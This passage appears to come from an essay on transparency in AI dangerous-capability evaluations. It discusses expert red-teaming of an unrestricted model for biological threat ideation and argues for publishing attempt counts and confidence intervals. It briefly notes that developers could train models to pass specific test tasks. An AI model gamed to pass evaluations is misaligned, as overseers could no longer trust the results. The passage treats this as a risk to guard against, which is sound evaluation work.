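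OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a short statement can leave open. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without its usual restrictions. It published none of their findings, because these might draw attention to harmful biology, but it quoted their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation", as Turner reports.

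The experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, so their verdict is weak evidence about what a trained virologist could get from the model. OpenAI could probably have reported how many hours the experts spent, how many attempts they made and what they would have counted as a dangerous idea, without revealing any biology.

Evaluators can usually publish their counts even when they have to keep the questions secret. SecureBio gives out only summary statistics, so that developers can't train their models to pass particular tasks. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to stop anyone taking its findings out of context. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "two successes in 30 tasks, with an interval of 0.8% to 22%", but a reader could see how much the test could have missed by chance. If even the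 counts have to stay private, the outside body can still confirm that the developer applied the rule it had submitted before the test.
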